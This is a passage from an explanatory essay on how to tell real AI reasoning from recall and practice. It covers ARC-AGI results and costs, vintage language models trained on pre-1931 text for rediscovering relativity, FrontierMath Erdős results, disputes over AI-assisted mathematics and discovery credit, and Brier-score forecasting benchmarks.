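A model with only 75 million parameters shows more clearly what practice can do. Cognizant trained it from scratch on ARC data, so it had none of the knowledge that a language model gets from the internet. Its design also suited the puzzles because it tracked the two dimensions of each grid. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on the first test therefore doesn't require broad intelligence, and much of the skill behind it may help little even on harder puzzles of the same kind.

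Success on the grids is also a surprisingly poor predictor of success in the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this if the model had practised grid puzzles without becoming much better at learning in general. However, games also require a model to remember what it has done over many moves, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much a poor memory can lower a score.

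It is harder to say whether practice explains Astra's success in the games. Developers could model new practice games on the three preview games available from July 2025 and the 25 public games available from March 2026. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. OpenAI says that the harness settings it used for Astra don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement doesn't cover what the model practised on.

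The public games may not be very good practice, though. According to ARC Prize, one of the winners in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden games. If Astra did practise on games like these, it still had to apply what it learned to hidden games with different rules. That would be generalisation across a family of games, which is narrower than the ability to handle any new situation.

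### Search and cost

A program can also solve puzzles by trying a huge number of rules. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and scored about 20%. If there are 100 such operations, a rule that uses three of them is one of a million combinations, and a rule that uses five is one of ten billion. Searching therefore works well for short rules but quickly becomes impractical as they get longer. ARC Prize follows Chollet's definition in not counting exhaustive search as intelligence.

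Some of the early progress was expensive. Chollet estimated that o3's 88% on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $3,400 per puzzle. A year later, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq at $30. Poetiq's system repeatedly tested and improved a proposed answer, a method called a refinement loop. Extra computing can help, but a cheap search can solve some of these puzzles too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for a program with no neural network, at $0.000035 per puzzle.

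Blind search is a poor explanation of Astra's results in the games, because Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did. The score counts every action, so a model that tries everything gets very little credit. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned which actions changed the picture and explored those, but reached only 12.58% on the hidden games.

But the score doesn't count the model's reasoning between actions. After working out what the controls do, a model can try thousands of sequences of moves in its reasoning, or in code if it has the tools, and then play only the best one. This is still search, but it works only if the model understands the rules well enough to predict what each move will do.

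Astra scored 99.9% on 55 hidden games at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost about 19 times the roughly $18 paid to a person for a completed game. It learned from less experience than people did, but its higher cost matters if efficiency includes money as well as experience.

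But spending more did not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A model that reasons longer before each move may finish in fewer moves. The Provider Adapter cost less and scored higher than the Standard harness, probably in part because the model didn't have to keep repeating its earlier reasoning.

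### How long a test stays new

ARC Prize can keep individual puzzles secret, but it has to publish the format so that people can take part, and developers then know what kind of problem to expect. Models took about five years to reach 88% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its launch, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its launch. Familiarity with the format isn't the only explanation, because models also improved greatly over this period, but the puzzles do become less novel once developers know the format.

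For this reason, a model's most informative score may be on a format announced after its training finished. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored at most 0.50%. The harness made learning difficult, so these scores don't necessarily show a complete failure to deal with something new. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The Duke harness contained human work on ARC games, so results with it aren't a fair test of the model alone. Testing Opus 4.6 with a general Provider Adapter on the hidden games would give a better idea of how much of the later rise in scores came from memory.

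ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where there is no fixed goal. Every ARC-AGI-3 game can be won, because a designer built in a way to win and at least two people found it. A physicist in 1904 had no guarantee that a better theory of space and time existed, or that anyone would recognise it.

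## Rediscovering relativity from old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Testers today know that relativity was there to be found, which a physicist in 1904 did not know. If the text contained nothing later than 1911, the model couldn't succeed by recall. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call a model trained only on historical text a "vintage language model", a phrase they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

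### What the model would have to find

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity deals with observers who move at constant speed. General relativity extends it to acceleration and gravity, and explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy recounts how Einstein got from the first theory to the second.

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. If the physicist releases objects of different weights together, they reach the floor together, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent within a small region.

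Gravity should therefore bend light. A beam that crosses the lift hits the far wall slightly lower than it would if the lift were not accelerating, because the lift gains speed while the light is crossing. But light crosses a lift three metres wide in ten billionths of a second. At the acceleration of gravity on Earth, the beam drops by only about 5 × 10^−16 metres, less than the width of a proton, so nobody could have noticed the effect in a laboratory.

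In 1912 Einstein turned to the mathematics of curvature, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. By 1913 they had almost the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly thought they would not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915.

The choice of 1911 matters because a complete library from that year would already contain the idea that Zahavy considers the hardest part. Einstein had published the link between acceleration and gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how far the Sun should bend starlight. A tester could still check whether a model had gone further, because Einstein's 1911 figure was about half the correct one. The full theory gives 1.75 arcseconds for light that just grazes the Sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

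### The Einstein Test

David Benrimoh and colleagues had already proposed a more formal version in *The Einstein Test* (2025), which presents it as a test for superintelligence. By May 2026 they had worked out this procedure:

1. The developers give the testers the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The system trains on this collection and may consult it during the test.
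3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to details that only later turned out to be important.
4. The system may ask for experiments. A team supplies the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. Otherwise the system may design its own experiment, and the team carries it out.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. Benrimoh and colleagues leave experts to settle several matters, including the time limit and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

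Formal equivalence to Einstein's equations is a poor standard for judging whether a model has rediscovered special relativity, though. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. By 1904 Lorentz had published essentially the same equations that Einstein derived a year later. Einstein's contribution was to drop the ether and treat a moving observer's time as real, though Henri Poincaré had called it "fictitious". A model trained on text up to 1904 could copy the equations from Lorentz, so graders would have to check how it interpreted them.

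### Disguising the theory

Training a new model is expensive, and testing a modern one on a disguised version of the discovery would be cheaper. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that leave out the technical terms of the field.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why this is difficult with relativity. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. The test used three historical episodes, including Einstein against Lorentz, and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the researchers renamed every symbol, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it still got Einstein against Lorentz right every time, because the expression √(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever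 the symbols are called. It was right in only 17 of 48 trials on the other four disguised episodes.

The fall suggests the model had relied on recognising the episodes. It also means a modern model's success with disguised relativity would prove very little.

### A model from before 1900

In 2026, Michael Hla attempted the historical test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. His prompts described puzzling observations and stated which assumptions were in doubt. The model sometimes answered that light comes in disconnected parts, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries its energy in separate packets.

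Hla thinks the most likely explanation is plausible parroting, meaning that the model produced suitable-sounding text without working anything out. Old books make this easy, because Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century writers often discussed his view, if only to explain why waves had replaced it. Einstein added that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency, so a packet of violet light carries nearly twice as much energy as one of red. A model that worked out this relationship from the observations would give much better evidence against parroting than one that only mentioned separate parts. Testers could also alter the observations to fit continuous waves. If the model still proposed separate parts just as often, it would not be using the observations.

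The prompts also supplied part of the discovery. Suppose physicists held 1,000 assumptions and one of them was wrong. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. If the prompt narrows the choice to four assumptions, its writer, who already knew which one was wrong, has supplied about 8 of those bits. Only 2 bits remain, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

A single added sentence can turn the discovery of special relativity into a school exercise. Imagine a clock in which a flash of light travels between two mirrors a distance L apart. For somebody travelling with the clock, one trip takes t₀ = L/c, where c is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways past you at speed v, you see the light follow a longer, diagonal path. Call the time it takes t. By Pythagoras's theorem,

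(ct)² = L² + (vt)²

Replacing L with ct₀ and solving for t gives

t = t₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

This is the formula behind the physics student's earlier calculation about a moving clock. The result depends on using the same c for both people, which a physicist who believed light travels at a fixed speed through the ether would not have done. A prompt that includes "assume that everyone measures the same speed of light" therefore supplies the difficult part and leaves only four lines of algebra.

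Training after pretraining can also introduce hindsight. Hla used modern models at this stage, and those models were trained on twentieth-century physics. If a modern model writes the practice examples, it can include later ideas. If it only grades the answers, it can still give higher scores for questioning the right assumption, and reinforcement learning then trains the vintage model to do so. Both can happen without the word "relativity" appearing anywhere.

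Levine and colleagues noticed a harmless example of this in talkie, a larger vintage model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and after this training a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. They hope to use vintage models as judges instead.

### talkie and the shortage of old text

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. This text discusses relativity, so Hassabis's test won't work on it. Its makers suggest testing it on later inventions such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

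The researchers began with programming because the vintage models were trained on text from before 1931, and the Python programming language dates from 1991. They showed the models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, though larger vintage models did somewhat better. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small edit of an example.

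In one problem, the prompt gave a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Asked to write the decoding function, the model copied the original and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model could also make that kind of edit by chance in 100 attempts. Still, the model had learned enough of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples to write a working function, which recall can't explain.

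Talkie has a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages, which makes the comparison with modern models unusually informative. The twin scores higher on standard tests. Removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halves the gap, and the two do about equally well in basic language and arithmetic. A twin could also help interpret a failure to discover relativity. If a modern model of the same size can't use relativity correctly even after reading about it, we should hardly expect the vintage model to discover it.

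Levine and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to transcription errors. Texts from before 1931 were printed or written on paper, and conventional text-recognition software makes many mistakes when transcribing them. In their experiments, training on these transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which are worse for this purpose than misspelt words.

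Talkie still contains some later facts. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed laws he had signed. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but a filter can miss a book with the wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. One such introduction to a physics textbook could spoil a test of whether a model can rediscover relativity.

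Other vintage models have cutoffs closer to the one Hassabis suggested. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, lists Ranke-4B, with 80 billion tokens and cutoffs from 1913 onwards, and TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens from before 1913. All of these training sets are small by modern standards. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has about 450 times as much text as Hla's, including a century of physics and mathematics that he had to leave out.

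*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, compares the models' losses in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. On text from before each model's cutoff, Hla's pretrained model averaged 1.46, talkie 1.14 and Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, 0.86. The comparison is rough because the cutoffs differ, but Hla's model seems to predict even the writing of its own period poorly. Sutskever's argument was about models that predict text very well, so this model's failure to discover relativity is hardly evidence against it.

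Small models also struggle with much simpler inventions. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, found that models about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not discover the number zero from arithmetic that didn't include it. The models improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those with earlier language training needed about half as many. A physicist in 1911 had no examples of general relativity to learn from. These results don't show whether much larger models would fail in the same way.

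Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They thought they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. *Chronologic* (2026), a September paper on how well models represent the past, still tested the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie. The version trained for conversation scored 22.6 on the paper's knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

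### Zahavy's argument that models can't jump

Zahavy argues that a language model would fail the test even with better text. He starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. You use deduction when you know that rain wets streets and that it has rained, and conclude that the street is wet. You use induction when you notice on many days that rain and wet streets go together, and infer the rule. You use abduction when you explain a wet street by supposing that it rained. Abduction can also produce a new rule when no known rule explains what you see.

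His argument runs as follows:

1. Einstein can't have reached general relativity by induction, because almost no observations disagreed with Newton.
2. He can't have deduced its basic principles either, since deduction has to start from principles.
3. So he got them by abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experiences such as falling or standing in an accelerating lift.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.
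5. So a language model could not have made the same leap.

Zahavy did not test any model. He accepts that a model could plausibly have derived general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and later results support this. The Russian article *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. The physicists who set the problems found that in several cases the model was right and their own solution was wrong. But the model did not choose the problems, and they called for known methods.

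The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Newton's theory showed no sign of error. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory could explain. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in that time, so the discrepancy is roughly one part in 12 million. This supports Zahavy's point that a system designed only to reduce its average error would have gained little by rebuilding physics. Astronomers themselves tried to explain the shift with an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. But by Zahavy's own account, the discrepancy was one of the reasons Einstein gave up his 1913 equations.

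Newton's theory itself had a much larger problem, because it says gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) scores such conflicts by counting the accepted principles a theory violates. General relativity would have scored very badly against the principles of 1900, but against those accepted after 1905 it violated almost none, while Newton's gravity violated at least two. The paper describes this as a reconstruction and doesn't claim that Einstein reasoned this way. Zahavy also mentions the clash and thinks a model could plausibly detect such contradictions in the scientific literature, but argues that finding a contradiction is much easier than knowing how to resolve it.

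That distinction is reasonable, but it means a lack of error signals can't be what stops a model. Zahavy's point about errors also applies mainly to training, because a model needs an error to change its parameters. Once trained, it can propose an explanation for anything a user describes, as models did in the invented-physics experiment.

Zahavy replies, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but can't invent an explanation for which no words exist yet. He calls the first ability ordinary abduction. Writing in January 2026, he gave Chollet's ARC puzzles as an example of a test of abduction, and models have almost mastered them since. If he is right that the puzzles require abduction, the remaining gap must lie in physical imagination.

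His main evidence for this is Einstein's statement that words played no part in his thinking, but people are not always good judges of how they think. Everyone who has fallen over has also had the physical experience that Einstein used, so while a body might be necessary for the discovery, it can't explain why Einstein made it and others didn't. Models may also get some of what they need from text, as Othello-GPT did with the board, and old physics books describe falling objects in great detail. We would need experiments to find out whether this is enough for a model to imagine the inside of an accelerating lift.

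Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) describes a similar design, so far only a proposal, in which a language model can call up a simulation at certain points in its reasoning.

### Choosing which idea to pursue

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI has not made a discovery like general relativity but locate the difficulty elsewhere. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough groups:

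| Discovery | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A new solution or prediction | Transistors | Predicting how proteins fold |
| A new equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A new mathematical framework or principle | General relativity | None |

Shalyt and colleagues don't think that models lack creativity, because AI systems have produced surprising moves in Go and unexpected results in mathematics. Models can easily generate new ideas, but they are bad at judging which ones are worth years of work. The researchers suggest that leading physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also teaches models to prefer what most experts would accept, whereas Einstein pursued relativity for about ten years.

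This fits the history better than Zahavy's account in one respect. Einstein and Grossmann had almost the right equations in 1913 but rejected them, so producing the idea was not enough. Zahavy treats that mistake as a failure of deduction that a machine might have avoided. Both descriptions seem fair, since Grossmann made an error in checking the equations, and Einstein then had to decide whether to keep looking for another way.

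The last cell of the table may need revising. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that reactions were mixed and that the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt".

Shalyt and colleagues support the 1911 test partly because it could help explain such disappointments. Perhaps AI has not found the next general relativity because no simple, testable theory is left to find. If models could rediscover old theories, or find the hidden laws of artificial worlds, but still produced no comparable new theory of the real world, the explanation might lie in physics rather than the models.

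### A test that almost everyone would fail

Nearly all the physicists alive in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, even though they had read the same books as Einstein. The Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from NewsNowGR, reports that Elon Musk objected to the proposed test for this reason. He argued that a system that passed would be superintelligent, so the test can't show when AI has reached general intelligence. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, says he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions. As a PhD student, he found that he couldn't come up with anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from minor variations, but nobody would conclude from this that he lacked general intelligence.

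A pass would therefore be strong evidence of ability, while a failure would be weak evidence against it. Testers could learn more from failures by dividing the task into stages, each giving the model less help than the one before. A model might derive the slowing of moving clocks once it has the principle of a constant speed of light, yet fail to propose that principle from the Michelson–Morley result. Another might propose it when told about the experiment, but fail to notice the problem when given only a library of old books. For comparison, ordinary physicists could attempt the same stages on unfamiliar problems.

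A model could pass the test by luck. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing the right idea, the chance that at least one of 200 answers contains it is about 87%. With the same 1% chance per answer, a model that gave one answer to each of three independent problems would have only a one in a million chance of getting all three right. Einstein's record is convincing partly because he succeeded repeatedly, with light, special relativity and gravity, within about ten years. A single model trained only on texts up to 1900 could attempt all three problems.

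The testers also need to let the model choose its own answer. If it writes 200 theories and a modern physicist picks the one that resembles relativity, the physicist has done what Shalyt and colleagues consider the hardest part.

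## Unsolved problems and future events

Testing whether a model can rediscover relativity is difficult because later physics can leak into its training text. A model can't recall the answer to an unsolved mathematics problem or a question about a future event, because nobody knows the answer yet.

A model working on an unsolved problem can still recall something useful, such as a method that solved a similar problem or a paper whose relevance experts overlooked. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. This was a useful literature search, but it didn't show that the model could solve the problems itself.

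Recall of a method is harder to rule out, and forbidding it would be unreasonable. The adding program applies an old method to 417 + 268, and mathematicians reuse old methods all the time. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases, from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. They warn that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

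### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site that were still open, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. He included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model has no internet access or human help, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

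A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose selections all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
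| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Branching patterns that a dense network must contain | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is to choose *n* different whole numbers so that no two selections from them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and the largest is half of 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had got the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that with enough numbers the fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture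 is false.

Astra can't have recalled this result, because nobody knew it. Luck is also a poor explanation for problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its solutions to each problem contained three distinct arguments. It is less clear how new the ideas were. Astra's proof for problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is a short counting argument that they call surprisingly elegant. Experts had evidently missed it for decades, but a short proof could still be a small change to a familiar one.

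The set is especially useful because it includes the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about earlier evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch reports that Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

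The zeros don't show that the other models couldn't do the mathematics, though. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to the unit distance problem, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

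Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. Future models may train on the solutions, so testers will have to leave the solved problems out when comparing those models.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in geometry, algebra, logic, computer science and other subjects. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt.

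That is roughly nine groups of results for every 100 problems. It isn't a success rate like Epoch's, because OpenAI chose which results were important enough to publish, some are only partial solutions, and outsiders can't see the whole list of problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

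OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about a third of the results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae in late November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

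Mathematicians make errors too. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. A few withdrawals out of 722 therefore don't discredit the rest, but they are a reason to give more weight to the results with Lean proofs.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians wanted to settle. Suppose the problem is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but someone mistakenly writes "some even number" in the formal version. Lean would then accept the one-line proof 4 = 2 + 2.

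Experts are having a subtler argument of this kind about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Proving that the theory is mathematically sound, or "exists", is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a proof of this half in October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by the company declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Peter Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official description of the problem excludes proofs that show that a limit exists without establishing certain properties of that limit. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. If he is right, the proof could be free of errors and still not answer the prize question.

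The written explanation may also differ from the formal proof. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean code, did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the answer is probably right, but a reader who studies the paper to learn how the model reached it may be studying the wrong argument.

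Mathematicians have barely started to judge how original the proofs are. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable and its citations often irrelevant, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". This is one expert's impression after one evening, but it suggests that the proof does more than rearrange known techniques.

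The Yang–Mills proof seems more conventional, since it builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem description, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He doubts that AI will soon solve the other half of the problem, where he sees no comparable work to build on.

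A larger claim followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the proof, but doesn't identify them or explain how they did it. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. Einstein also depended on other people's mathematics, so that reliance doesn't settle how much the model contributed.

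### Who discovered what

A finding can also reach a model before anyone publishes it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

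The most useful evidence in this dispute would be dated records showing what the group told Claude, what Anthropic's researchers gave it, and whether the group's conversations could have entered its training data. A search of the scientific literature can't settle the dispute, because it would miss anything the group had typed into a conversation. Laboratory tests can't settle it either, because they can show that the enzymes work but not who first worked out what they do.

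Proof that Claude had received the findings wouldn't prove that it used them, but, as with a leaked test question, it would make the discovery much weaker evidence of what Claude could have found alone.

The Navier–Stokes solution led to a similar dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Epoch's test is better protected against such a dispute because Epoch fixed the list of problems in advance, cut off internet access during the attempts and can publish records of them. The test can't fully rule out that a private idea had entered the training data, but that is a less likely explanation for five solutions on different subjects.

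### Research questions

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean. In AInstein, the study by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues that disguises published discoveries, models solved over 70% of the problems but rarely by the published method. A model that recalled the paper would probably have proposed the paper's method, so the difference is some evidence against recall. It also makes the score depend more on the judge, who can't simply compare the proposal with a method known to work and may be convinced by one that would fail when tried.

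*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from unpublished AI research and had the original researchers judge the results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The judges might also have preferred their own approach, though they were unusually well placed to see what the agents had missed.

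Models have done better on unpublished questions in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but whose proofs they had never posted. In its second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. The referees assessed answers to precisely stated questions, unlike the judges in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. An open-ended project also requires the researcher to decide which experiment is worth running and whether its result means anything.

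### Forecasting

Questions about the future can be asked in every subject, and the answers eventually become known. Next-token prediction usually concerns text that somebody has already written, whereas a forecaster has to give a probability to something nobody yet knows.

Testers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a model forecasts three events:

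| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Its average is about 0.16. Somebody who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on this score by giving the probabilities they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores a worse 0.30. As with loss, even the best possible forecaster doesn't reach zero when events are uncertain.

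A forecaster can get a good score without much insight. If only 5% of bills in some parliament become law, a forecaster who says 5% for every bill scores about 0.05 without reading any of them. Scores are therefore comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, or when testers adjust for difficulty. Testers also have to collect the forecasts before the events. If they ask about last year's election and let the model search the web, it may find the result on a page written afterwards.

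ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend in a straight line suggested that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Only the scores of newer models on events that have since happened can confirm this projection.

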